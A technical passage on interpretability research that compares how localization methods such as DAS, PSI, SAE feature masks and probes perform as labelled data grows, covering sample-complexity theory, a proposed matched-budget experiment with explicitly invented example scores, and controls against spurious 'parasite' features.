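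The ablation partly answers whether DAS leads MIB's ranking only because of its labels. PSI scores 76 for the answer's position in Gemma, while the mask over SAE features scores 51 even though it trained on MIB's counterfactual answers. The lead of a learned subspace therefore doesn't depend on having the correct answers as targets. But PSI still trains on a smooth version of the test metric, and on filtered prompts its targets point to the same letters as the correct answers, so the training signal is largely unchanged even though no labelling is needed.

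### Science questions that the model gets wrong

A model's answers differ from the correct answers only when it makes mistakes. Muratore and Mathis therefore trained on 2,241 easy science questions without filtering them. Gemma-2-2B answers 79.7% of these correctly, so about 455 of the correct labels differ from the model's answers.

Programmable Semantic Interventions compares four targets at layer 17, again with 16 directions and 768 updates. The first is the model's full distribution over the four options, as in PSI. The second keeps the probability of the model's top option but spreads the rest evenly over the other three. The third puts all the probability on the model's top option, which amounts to DAS with model-supplied labels. The fourth puts all the probability on the correct option.

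The test set has 589 pairs made from 1,178 questions, each used once. It excludes four questions whose text also appeared in training. The score is the share of pairs in which the altered model gives the same answer that the unaltered model gives to the source question, even when that answer is wrong, as it is in 111 pairs.

| Training target | All 589 pairs (%) | 111 pairs with a wrong source answer (%) | MIB's own score (%) |
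|---|---|---|---|
| Model's full distribution | 94.8 | 85.9 | 70.0 |
| Top option with its probability | 95.2 | 84.7 | 70.0 |
| Top option only | 92.9 | 79.3 | 68.3 |
| Correct option | 92.4 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| No intervention | 25.6 | 30.6 | – |

The choice of target makes little difference over all pairs, but on the 111 pairs PSI scores 13.8 points higher than training on correct answers, or about 15 pairs. About half of this gain (7.2 points) comes from training on the model's own top option instead of the correct one. Including the model's confidence adds 5.4 points, and the rest of its distribution adds 1.2. This breakdown is rough because results for the sharper targets vary across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points for correct answers and 3.9 for the model's top option.

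Labels taken from the model's own answers do better than correct labels because a correct label can train the subspace to transfer something the model did not have. Suppose the correct option in the source question is the second, but the model believes it is the third. Its activation should then carry "third", but the correct label trains the subspace to make the base answer "second". An investigator who wants to know what the model represents would do better to use the model's answer, even when the correct one is readily available.

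Confidence matters because the model is often unsure even when it is right. On training questions that it answers correctly, it gives the top option an average probability of 0.78. PSI reproduces the source's distribution much more closely than the sharper targets do. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, is 0.020 for PSI, 0.117 when the target is the model's top option and 0.090 when it is the correct option. Part of this gap comes from overconfidence. Softening each method's output by a single fitted factor reduced the two larger figures to about 0.06, still three times PSI's.

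The ranking depends on the score. On MIB's score, which excludes the model's mistakes, training on correct answers ranks first, with 71.5 to PSI's 70.0, although the gap is about as large as the variation between seeds. Each training target does best on the measure closest to it, much as multi-task DAS does on RAVEL's Disentangle score. Researchers comparing label budgets therefore need to decide whether they are testing for the right answer or the model's answer before they can say which labels are more useful.

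### Continents in a list of countries

On RAVEL, where the model's own answers make poor targets, DAS scores higher than PSI on all three city attributes in both Gemma and Llama. The largest gap is for the continent attribute in Llama, where DAS scores 75 and PSI scores 64. Even a random subspace of the same size scores 62, because half of the test pairs test an attribute that should stay the same. PSI reaches 77 at its best layer, so it does find some information about the continent, but over most of the network it is hardly better than the random subspace.

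The list of answers may be partly to blame. Muratore and Mathis used a single list for all three attributes, containing the first token of every country, continent and language in the dataset. When PSI prompts the model for a city's continent, the model can also spread its probability over countries and languages. Its top answer on the list is the correct continent for only 43.8% of prompts, so the most probable answer is wrong in more than half of the targets. A list of only the continents would rule out many of these errors, but Muratore and Mathis do not report trying one.

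These RAVEL figures also come from the published DAS baselines, without a rerun at matched data and updates like the one for the colour questions. The gap of 3 to 11 points therefore doesn't directly measure the value of correct labels. That value could be measured by training DAS on the same random pairs as PSI, once with the true continents and once with the answers PSI gets from the model.

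## Why a method can lead with few labels and trail with many

Statistical theory gives a reason to expect that some rankings of localization methods would change with fewer labels. A method that picks from a fixed list of candidates has little to learn and soon stops improving, while a method that can find any direction may start badly but improve for longer. The crossover is the number of labels at which two methods' learning curves cross.

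### Fourteen bits and half a million numbers

DAS has to learn a subspace. Its matrix W has k rows of d numbers, but not all of these are free. Making the rows orthonormal removes k(k + 1)/2 of them, and rotating the rows within the subspace, which doesn't change the intervention, accounts for another k(k − 1)/2. That leaves

free parameters = k(d − k)

With 128 directions in an activation of 4,096 numbers, there are 507,904 free parameters.

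An SAE's directions are fixed before labelling starts, so the labels are needed only to choose among its features. Choosing one of 16,384 features takes log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits, and a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit. If every feature were active on a random half of the texts, about one wrong feature would match all 14 labels by luck. With 20 labels, the chance that any wrong feature would match all 20 would be under 2%.

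These counts seem to imply that DAS needs tens of thousands of times as many labels as feature selection does. Yet on MIB's colour questions, DAS led with 110 training questions while adjusting about 24,000 numbers for each. One reason is that a labelled pair brings more information than its label. For every pair, training computes a gradient g, a list of d numbers showing how a small change to each entry of the activation would affect the loss. If Δ is the source activation minus the base activation, the gradient for W is

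(WΔ)gᵀ + (Wg)Δᵀ

Each pair therefore moves the rows of W along only two directions, Δ and g. The label determines only the target answer, and the rest comes from the language model.

A method can also fail with many pairs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs to locate a carry in two versions of a model. Its accuracy on 64 held-out pairs was 1.6% in one version and 12.5% in the other, and it was about as low on the tuning pairs. The method may have needed more pairs, or the layer it searched may have no subspace that controls the carry.

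### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) challenged the rule of thumb that a model needs about as many examples as it has parameters. It compared two classifiers that both have one weight per input and an offset. Naive Bayes estimates the distribution of each input within each class, then combines the estimates as if the inputs were independent. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to fit the labels.

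With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes. But the number of examples it needs to approach its best performance can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, while for naive Bayes it can grow with the logarithm of that number. Going from 512 inputs to 4,096 would then multiply the requirement by eight for logistic regression and by about 1.3 for naive Bayes.

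Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes tended to lead with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the number grew. In a few cases, mostly small datasets, logistic regression never caught up.

This applies to localization because a linear probe is a logistic regression and difference-in-means is close to naive Bayes, giving the same direction as naive Bayes if every neuron has the same variance. The probe and difference-in-means could therefore cross over even though they use the same labels and neither uses a dictionary. AxBench found no significant difference between them in detection at 144 labels, but did not test them with fewer.

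The logarithmic result requires a constant fraction of the inputs to carry information about the class, so that the total signal grows with the number of inputs. Naive Bayes needs few labels because it ignores correlations between inputs. Ng and Jordan point out that a version that estimates every correlation loses most of this advantage. Their analysis leaves out regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, which most practical probes use and which can help when labels are scarce.

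A method that levels off early does not necessarily lead early. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to more than two classes and tests it on the activations of pretrained vision models. Naive Bayes levelled off sooner in every setting, but it led with few examples and trailed with many only in models pretrained on labelled images. Language models are pretrained mostly on unlabelled text, so these experiments only weakly support expecting the same crossover in them.

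### When the best representation depends on the dataset size

The argument also applies to choosing a classifier's input, which is closer to choosing between SAE features and raw activations. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example. The label is 1 if an odd number of bits in a hidden subset of d bits are on. One representation is a copy of the label with occasional errors, and the other is the raw bits.

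If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, it gives 90% accuracy almost immediately but never improves. The raw bits are nearly useless until there are about d examples, when solving linear equations reveals the hidden subset and accuracy reaches 100%. An SAE feature that roughly matches a concept is like the noisy copy.

The same thing happened with real data. Whitney and colleagues trained classifiers on three representations of handwritten digits and measured the loss on held-out examples, where lower is better.

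| Representation | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained without labels on the digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |
| Network trained on other images | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |

The representation learned without labels went from first to last. With 60 labels, though, none of the three was good enough to be useful, so the early lead had little practical value. The last column avoids this problem by giving the number of labels each representation needs to reach a fixed target loss.

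### A worked case with one direction

A simple model shows what determines the crossover. Suppose the average activations of two classes differ by δ along one direction, and each of the d dimensions has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The investigator has n labelled texts, half from each class.

Each class average has a noise variance of σ²/(n/2) = 2σ²/n in every dimension. Subtracting the averages doubles this to 4σ²/n, and over d dimensions the squared length of the error is about 4σ²d/n. The true difference has squared length δ². The squared cosine between the difference-in-means direction and the truth is therefore about

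cos² = δ² / (δ² + 4σ²d/n)

A cosine of 1 means that the two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The same expression appears in a theorem about classification error in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (Fan and Fan, 2008). The paper studies problems such as classifying tumours from thousands of genes and a few dozen samples, where small errors in many averages add up until the classifier is no better than guessing.

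Now suppose that the investigator has an SAE feature whose direction has a fixed cosine c with the truth. Setting cos² equal to c² and solving for n gives the crossover:

n = 4σ²d c² / (δ²(1 − c²))

Gemma-2-2B has d = 2,304. With σ = 1 and δ = 10, difference-in-means overtakes a feature with c = 0.8 at about 164 labels, and one with c = 0.5 at about 31. If all the neurons share the separation of 10 equally, each neuron's average shifts by only about a fifth of its noise. Halving δ quadruples both crossovers. If δ² grows in proportion to d, the crossovers don't move, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine how many labels are needed.

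The next table shows how difference-in-means improves with more labels. The last column is for an interchange intervention that swaps the activation along the estimated direction. This swap moves the base towards the source by a fraction cos² θ of the true difference, where θ is the angle between the estimated and true directions.

| Labels | Cosine with the truth | AUROC for detection | Share of the difference moved |
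|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.987 | 10% |
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.9998 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.72 | Above 0.9999 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | Above 0.9999 | 92% |

With ten labels, detection is almost perfect, but a swap moves the concept only a tenth of the way. A detection test could therefore miss a crossover that matters a great deal for interventions.

The crossover can also depend on how the test scores an intervention. Suppose the model's answer flips once the activation passes the midpoint between the classes. The swap must then move the activation by more than half of the difference between them, and difference-in-means needs about 92 labels to do that. The feature with c = 0.5 moves it by only a quarter of the difference and never flips the answer, so difference-in-means takes the lead at about 92 labels instead of 31. The feature with c = 0.8 moves it by 64% and flips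 the answer from the start, so difference-in-means eventually ties with it.

### Choosing the wrong feature

So far the investigator has known which feature to use. Suppose instead that the labels have to identify it, and that the investigator picks the feature along which the class averages differ most. The right feature scores about δc. The wrong ones score only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2σ/√n, but there are many of them. The largest of m such chance scores is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above zero, or 4.4 for 16,384 features. The right feature starts to stand out when δc exceeds that maximum, which happens at

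n ≈ 8σ² ln m / (δ²c²)

| Separation δ | Cosine c | Labels to find the feature | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 164 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 30 | 4,096 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 78 | 768 |

The SAE feature leads reliably only between the label count needed to identify it reliably and the count at which difference-in-means overtakes it. A weaker concept raises both counts by the same factor, so their ratio depends on c, d and m, but not on δ or σ. When c falls below about 0.3, the second count is smaller than the first, so the SAE never has a reliable lead.

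The crossover comes at fewer labels if the investigator sometimes selects the wrong feature. Suppose the investigator finds the feature with c = 0.8 only half the time, and the wrong features are unrelated to the concept. The average squared cosine then drops from 0.64 to 0.32, and difference-in-means overtakes at about 43 labels instead of 164.

In this model, an SAE with good features would lead over much of the range from 2 to 1,024 labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from SAEs anywhere in that range, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be far from true for typical concepts and SAEs.

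### Topics, speakers and other shared noise

Real texts differ in topic, style and length, and each of these differences affects many neurons together. If 100 of the 2,304 directions have a noise standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the total noise variance rises from 2,304 to 12,204, and the crossover with the c = 0.8 feature moves from 164 labels to about 868.

The same noise makes the feature harder to find. With ten labels, the score of a feature for an irrelevant topic that varies this much fluctuates by chance with a standard deviation of about 6.3, while the right feature with c = 0.5 scores about 5. A single topic feature would outscore the right one about 40% of the time, and there may be dozens of them. With 100 labels, that probability falls to about 1%. Shared noise therefore increases the number of labels both methods need, and which method it affects more depends on the concept.

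Kantamneni and colleagues rank features by the raw difference between class averages, which favours features that vary a lot. Ranking by a t-statistic, which divides each difference by its estimated noise, would help. Fan and Fan prove that, under certain conditions, selecting features this way finds all the relevant ones and no others with probability approaching 1, even when the number of candidates grows much faster than the number of samples.

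Extra labels also help less when the examples share a source of noise. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. Two directions for "angry", each computed from half of the speakers, had a cosine of only 0.65, close to the 0.60 between "angry" from one half and "surprise" from the other. Roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions in the full dataset came from using the same speakers. More recordings of those ten people would not average out their voices, so this is another reason to count speakers or cities as well as labelled examples.

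Splitting the data like this can also estimate the cosine with the true direction when that direction is unknown. In the simple model, the cosine between directions estimated from two independent halves equals the square of each one's cosine with the true direction. A value of 0.65 would therefore mean that each estimate has a cosine of about 0.81 with whatever direction they share. But the nearness of "surprise" suggests that this shared direction is partly general excitement.

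Pairing texts can reduce the noise. If the two texts differ only in the concept, subtracting one activation from the other cancels much of what they have in common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring the average cosine between these differences and the overall steering vector, to see whether a single direction fits them all. However, a low average doesn't rule out a single direction. With unpaired texts in the simple model, each individual difference has a cosine of only about 0.15 with the true direction, even though one direction fits the concept exactly.

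### Split features and poor dictionaries

An SAE may split a concept among several features. If four orthogonal features carry equal shares, each has a cosine of 0.5 with the concept. Together they cover the concept completely, but picking the right four out of 16,384 takes about 51 bits. Picking 16 takes about 180 bits and picking 128 takes about 1,075, all before fitting any weights. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes trained on up to 1,024 examples performed better with more features. This suggests that many of their concepts had no single good feature, and that the 14-bit figure for picking one feature is too low.

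The dictionary itself may also be poor. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from known concepts and found that the features SAEs learned pointed in substantially wrong directions. Training on more unlabelled data did not fix this. A slower, classical form of dictionary learning recovered 100 concepts almost perfectly from about 1,000 samples. With 5,000 concepts, however, its directions had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and it recovered the concepts about as poorly as the SAEs did. In the simple model, difference-in-means overtakes a feature with that cosine (c = 0.25) after about six labels.

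Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained classifiers on eight text datasets with Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 94.6% with SAE features, 95.6% with raw activations and 95.8% with the classical dictionary. A better dictionary may therefore remove the SAE's deficit, but a gain of 0.2 points over raw activations is little reason to prefer one when labels are plentiful.

The simple model may also overestimate the supervised method. It assumes that a linear direction becomes perfect with enough labels, but when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, the concepts interfere with one another. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if 100 out of a million concepts are active at once, a non-linear method could recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one would need about 20,000. In their artificial data, the classical dictionary also did better than a linear probe on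 combinations of concepts missing from the training set (0.92 compared with 0.83), as long as there were no more than 500 concepts. The supervised method might therefore never catch up with a good enough dictionary on such combinations.

### Predicting without controlling

A probe can even get worse at interventions as it gets better at detection. Suppose that one neuron holds the concept's value plus some noise, and another holds the same noise alone:

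H₁ = y + e

H₂ = e

Here y is 0 or 1. Subtracting H₂ from H₁ gives y, so with enough labels a probe will learn that combination and classify perfectly. But replacing the activation of a base with y = 0 along the probe's direction with that of a source with y = 1 raises H₁ by only a half and lowers H₂ by a half, although the concept never affects H₂. Difference-in-means converges to H₁ alone, and swapping along it transfers the whole concept along with some noise. As labels increase, the probe may therefore overtake difference-in-means at detection but fall behind it at interventions, which would fit the gap between detection and steering in AxBench.

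If the model doesn't use the information in that layer, no number of class labels will help, whereas with DAS you can see the failure because the loss will stay high.

### No label bound for DAS

There seems to be no published theorem on how many counterfactual pairs DAS needs. The nearest results concern simpler problems. A theorem in the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) gives the smallest error that any method can guarantee, up to a constant, when it looks for one direction of extra variance in unlabelled data. If the direction uses only s of d neurons and the extra variance has strength θ, the error is at least proportional to

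(1/θ) √(s log(ed/s) / n)

where e is about 2.718. With 4,096 neurons, the formula implies that a direction using 512 of them takes about 15 times as many samples as one using 16, and halving the strength quadruples the number. Restricting DAS to a few neurons or principal components might reduce its need for labels in a similar way, but the theorem doesn't cover training through a language model.

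A proof for DAS would also have to distinguish a real alignment from a lucky fit. *Position* (2026) lists, as one of the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, that gradient-based search finds "genuine alignments rather than statistical artifacts". The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) likewise calls for statistical tests that account for screening thousands of neurons at once. The risk of a lucky fit with DAS is greatest with few pairs and a large subspace, because many different choices of W can then fit the training answers equally well.

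## How to run and read a matched-budget learning curve

Neither RAVEL nor MIB shows how DAS, a probe and an SAE mask compare on one concept as the number of labels grows. Researchers could measure this with existing data and software. RAVEL's continent attribute is a convenient case because each label is a single fact about a city, and there are enough cities to keep some out of training entirely.

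### Drawing the labels

The investigator chooses one model, one layer and one SAE, and sets aside 200 test cities. All three methods intervene at the last token of the city's name. The main score is interchange intervention accuracy on pairs of test cities from different continents, so a method that copies nothing scores about zero. A second score measures how often the intervention leaves the city's country and language unchanged.

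The investigator then shuffles the remaining cities and takes the first 8, 32, 128 and 512, so that each training set contains the smaller ones. If the sets were drawn independently, a curve could drop from 8 to 32 labels because the second set happened to contain less useful cities. All three methods learn from the same sets.

| Labelled cities | For training | For tuning | Ordered training pairs | Updates in one pass |
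|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| 32 | 24 | 8 | 552 | 35 |
| 128 | 96 | 32 | 9,120 | 570 |
| 512 | 384 | 128 | 147,072 | 9,192 |

The last two columns assume one prompt per city and batches of 16, and they include pairs on the same continent.

Labels used for tuning count toward the budget, so the point marked 8 means eight labels in total. With eight cities, the two held out for tuning make only two ordered pairs, which is too few to choose settings. At that budget, it is better to fix every method's settings in advance, using a different attribute, and train on all eight cities.

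The investigator repeats the procedure with 20 shuffles, each with a new random seed. Changing only the seed is not enough, because the results also depend on which examples are drawn. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, accuracy varied by about 0.9 points over three seeds, but every seed used the same prompts. Eight cities drawn at random might include six in Europe and none in Africa. Balancing the draw by continent would prevent this, but the investigator would have to know each city's continent before choosing which cities to label.

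RAVEL's Llama2-7B version has 800 cities, which is barely enough for this design. Removing the test cities leaves 600, and any two sets of 512 drawn from those share at least 424 cities, so the results at 512 labels would look more stable than they are. The full list has 3,552 cities, although the model will not know all of them.

For each shuffle, the investigator subtracts the SAE mask's score from DAS's, then averages the differences. Suppose each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.095 across the 20 shuffles. If the two methods' scores were uncorrelated, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.030. If good and bad samples affect both methods, giving a correlation of 0.55, the standard error falls to 0.020, but an analysis that ignores the pairing would still give 0.030.

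All 20 shuffles use the same test cities, so averaging over the shuffles cannot remove the chance error that comes from which cities are in the test set. A bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data, should therefore resample both the shuffles and the test cities. It should resample whole cities rather than individual pairs, because pairs that share a city tend to succeed or fail together.

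Three methods, four budgets and 20 shuffles make 240 training runs, not counting tuning. This is feasible, since *Programmable Semantic Interventions* used 1,188 runs for its localization results and about 200 GPU-hours for the whole project.

### An invented crossover near 45 labels

The scores below are invented. They show what the experiment might produce for two of the methods.

| Labelled cities | DAS | SAE mask | DAS minus SAE mask |
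|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.02 |
| 128 | 0.60 | 0.54 | +0.06 |
| 512 | 0.66 | 0.55 | +0.11 |

The difference changes sign between 32 and 128 labels. It rises by 0.08 over that interval and has to rise by 0.02 to reach zero, so the curves cross a quarter of the way along. On a logarithmic scale, this gives

crossover = 32 × (128/32)^(0.02/0.08) ≈ 45 labels

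On a linear scale, the same calculation gives 56. We can't tell from the data which estimate is right, because nobody has measured anything between 32 and 128 labels. Adding a run at 64 labels would help more than a better formula.

Noise affects the estimated crossover more than the scale does. The next table shows the range that would contain about 95% of the estimated crossovers if the investigator repeated the whole experiment many times.

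| Standard error of each difference | Range of estimated crossovers |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32 to 58 |
| 0.02 | 23 to 74 |
| 0.03 | 17 to 119 |

With a standard error of 0.02, DAS would appear to be ahead at 32 labels in about one experiment in six. These ranges treat the errors at different budgets as independent. Nested training sets make the errors rise and fall together, and in the extreme case the middle range widens to between 19 and 89. So nesting makes the shape of each curve easier to read but does not locate the crossover precisely. With a standard error of 0.02, the investigator could safely report that the SAE mask leads at 8 labels and DAS leads at 128 and 512, with the crossover somewhere between 8 and 128.

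A single average would hide how the ranking changes with the number of labels. Over the four budgets, DAS averages 0.545 and the SAE mask 0.525, so someone with eight labels who relied on the average would choose DAS, which is 7 points worse at that budget. The average also depends on the largest budget tested. Without the run at 512 labels, the SAE mask leads by 0.517 to 0.507.

Reporting the best seed instead of the mean inflates a method's score, and the inflation grows with the number of seeds. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 0.85 for the highest of three. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* plots both the maximum and the mean over ten runs. The maximum is appropriate there because the paper tests whether a good alignment exists, but an investigator who wants to know how well a method will do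 with 32 labels needs the mean.

### Equal labels, unequal updates

Equal numbers of labels alone do not make a comparison fair. If every run makes one pass over its pairs, DAS gets 2 updates with 8 labels and 9,192 with 512. Its curve would rise even if the extra cities added no useful information, because DAS would train for more updates.

Holding the number of updates fixed removes this problem and is the right choice for comparing different kinds of supervision for the same type of subspace. The matched comparison of DAS and PSI fixed it at 768 updates. The two methods still used different optimisers, and DAS's loss covered the whole vocabulary, while the usual version of PSI scored only the listed answers.

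It is better to train each method until it stops improving, because a fixed number of updates could favour whichever method learns fastest. A probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, which standard software finds quickly. A mask has to be trained until its temperature has finished falling, or some of its values will remain between 0 and 1. DAS may need longer than either. One can double the number of updates until the training loss hardly changes, which requires no extra labels. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, a steering controller worked about equally well in subspaces trained for 8, 32 or 64 passes, with success rates of 89.6%, 90.4% and 90.2%.

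Training to convergence can hurt at the smallest budget. With batches of 16, 768 updates would go through the 30 pairs from six cities about 410 times. Stopping early might improve the score on new cities, but choosing when to stop takes tuning labels, which the smallest budget does not include. The investigator could report both the converged result and the result after a fixed number of updates.

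The comparison also needs a rule for how many directions each method can use. A probe gives at most one direction per continent, so six in total, while Sun and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions for HyperDAS and settled on 128. Restricting DAS to six directions would test whether training on interventions finds better directions than training a classifier. Tuning the subspace size would test DAS as people use it. Both results are useful, but if DAS with 128 directions beats a probe with six, the gain could come from the intervention training, the extra directions, or both.

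Tuning effort should match as well. If you try 18 combinations of settings for DAS and only three for the probe, DAS is more likely both to get a good setting and to get a lucky tuning score. With few tuning cities, luck may account for most of the apparent gain.

Choosing the layer raises the same problem on a larger scale. If 32 layers are equally good and their errors are independent, the best will score about two standard deviations above the average. The errors are largest with few labels, so reporting the best layer raises that end of the curve most and makes additional labels look less useful than they are. The layer could be chosen using a different attribute, but that could favour a method that happens to work well at that layer. Averaging over layers is fairer, but it takes more compute and can hide where a method works. On MIB's multiple-choice questions, for example, PSI works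 best at the answer's letter in early layers and at the last token in late ones.

### Random subspaces, shuffled continents and untrained models

A flexible method may score well on the test cities only because it has learned to create the effect specified by its training labels. Sun and colleagues extend this concern to all powerful interpretability methods. Several controls can detect the problem, and the investigator should run them at every budget.

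The simplest control is a random subspace with the same number of directions, which scores well on MIB's version of RAVEL. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports that it averages 50% over layers for the country attribute in Gemma-2-2B, one point above the SAE mask and seven points below DAS. Without this control, a reader might assume that both methods had located the attribute.

Another useful baseline is to leave the activation unchanged. For the name variable in the indirect-object task, this baseline gives the expected answer on 100% of pairs, so we cannot tell from accuracy whether any method has located that variable.

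Training on shuffled labels measures how much a method can memorise. The investigator gives each training city a random continent, builds the pairs from these false facts, and trains as before. High accuracy on the training pairs shows that the method can memorise arbitrary facts. Accuracy on new cities should be no better than chance, because the false facts follow no rule. Researchers developed this kind of control for probes, and *CausalGym* applied it to interventions.

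A different test is to run the method on an untrained model, as Geiger and colleagues did to check DAS. If the method succeeds, the behaviour must come from the method, not the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* repeated this test on Pythia, a family of small open language models, with the indirect-object task. Non-linear alignment maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models. On the largest model tested, which has 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps followed the model's own accuracy more closely, but sometimes exceeded it.

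The same paper proves that, under certain conditions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm for the task the network solves. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for every possible answer, each layer has an activation that produces it. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table, using the activations to identify the base and source and substituting an activation that gives the answer the algorithm requires.

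The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of pairs or that it would work on new inputs. In one of the paper's experiments, a map learned on one set of names did badly on a test set with different names. This is a strong reason to test on unseen cities. Arad and colleagues note that MIB's private test set for the indirect-object task likewise has names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data.

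### Parasite features

The theorem about unrestricted maps does not apply to ordinary DAS, because DAS can only rotate activations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the maps to linear ones is not a complete defence. A parasite feature connects a direction that separates the inputs by some property to a direction that changes the output, although the two are unrelated in the model's normal computation.

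Their main illustration is the false hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. A version with two neurons shows how DAS could confirm it. The first neuron holds −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but nothing later in the model reads it. The second makes the verb plural when it is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so it holds −0.5 for each:

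man = (−1, −0.5)

woman = (1, −0.5)

Suppose DAS learns the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by (2, 0), so replacing the man's value along the diagonal with the woman's adds 1 to both neurons. The result is (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. Every swap between the two genders therefore gives the answer the hypothesis predicts, even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

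This works only because the gender neuron varies so much. If it held −0.3 and 0.3, the swap would add only 0.3 to the second neuron, and the verb would stay singular. DAS cannot amplify the signal, because it reads and writes along the same direction. A general linear map can read along one direction r and write along another, w:

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

Sutter and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can produce parasite features, though the conditions for rotations are stricter. Most of their experiments use a map only slightly more flexible than the one in DAS. Their map applies a rotation and then a linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates.

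They tested this map on the carry in two-digit addition, where MIB's results for DAS were inconclusive. In Llama-3.1-8B, it found a feature that changed the answer by 10, as the carry hypothesis predicts. They then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, and each map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying a one should not add 7 to the answer, so success at changing the answer by 10 is weak evidence for a carry variable.

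Removing the two-dimensional subspace supported this interpretation. The model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.1% on average. Models can compensate for a missing part, so this does not prove that the subspace plays no role.

Mapping the two dimensions is a more direct check. The researchers moved activations to different points on the plane and recorded how the output changed. For a parasite feature, one direction separated the inputs and a perpendicular direction changed the output. For genuine subject-verb agreement, inputs with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and inputs with plural subjects lay in the plural region.

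Ordinary DAS may also find parasite features in practice. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations made gender control the verb about as well as the more flexible map did. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether those rotations had found parasite features.

Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024, in which an intervention combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Several of DAS's developers reasonably replied that this need not be a fault, since a genuine representation can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. That defence works when both directions concern the same concept, but it is less convincing when one carries gender and the other controls the number of the verb. Sutter and colleagues accept that such contrived examples do little harm, because no one would propose them as explanations. The danger is greater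 when the hypothesis is plausible, as with the carry.

### When a rising curve reflects fitting

More labels can improve a parasite feature as well as a genuine one, because each additional pair helps the method estimate which direction separates the inputs and which one changes the answer. The carry experiment used 34,400 training pairs and tested on 1,000 held-out sums, and the parasite feature still went undetected.

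In another experiment, testing on new words also failed to expose a shortcut. Sutter and colleagues trained their map on 600 pairs to make a sentence's topic (food or entertainment) control whether Llama judged the sentence positive or negative. They then tested it on sentences with different nouns and adjectives. Swapping the topic still multiplied the probability of the target judgement, relative to the other, by about 37. A curve that rises on unseen cities therefore rules out simple memorisation, but the method may still have learned a general shortcut.

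Training DAS on a false but consistent rule would test for this on RAVEL. The investigator could swap the continents in the training answers, so that a source city in Asia should make the model answer "Africa", one in Africa "Europe", and so on. Unlike shuffled labels, this rule applies equally well to new cities. If DAS learns it as easily as the true rule, its success with the true rule is poor evidence that the model stores the continent in that subspace. If the curve for the true rule rises much faster, the labels are probably helping DAS find something the model already uses.

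The same test would also make the comparison between DAS and the SAE mask more informative. The mask can only select from existing features, so it may have less freedom to learn the false rule. In the invented example, DAS leads by 11 points with 512 labels. If it also led by 11 points on the false rule, its advantage might come entirely from creating effects more easily.

Failing these controls would not show that the model has no variable for the continent, as Sutter and colleagues point out about the carry.
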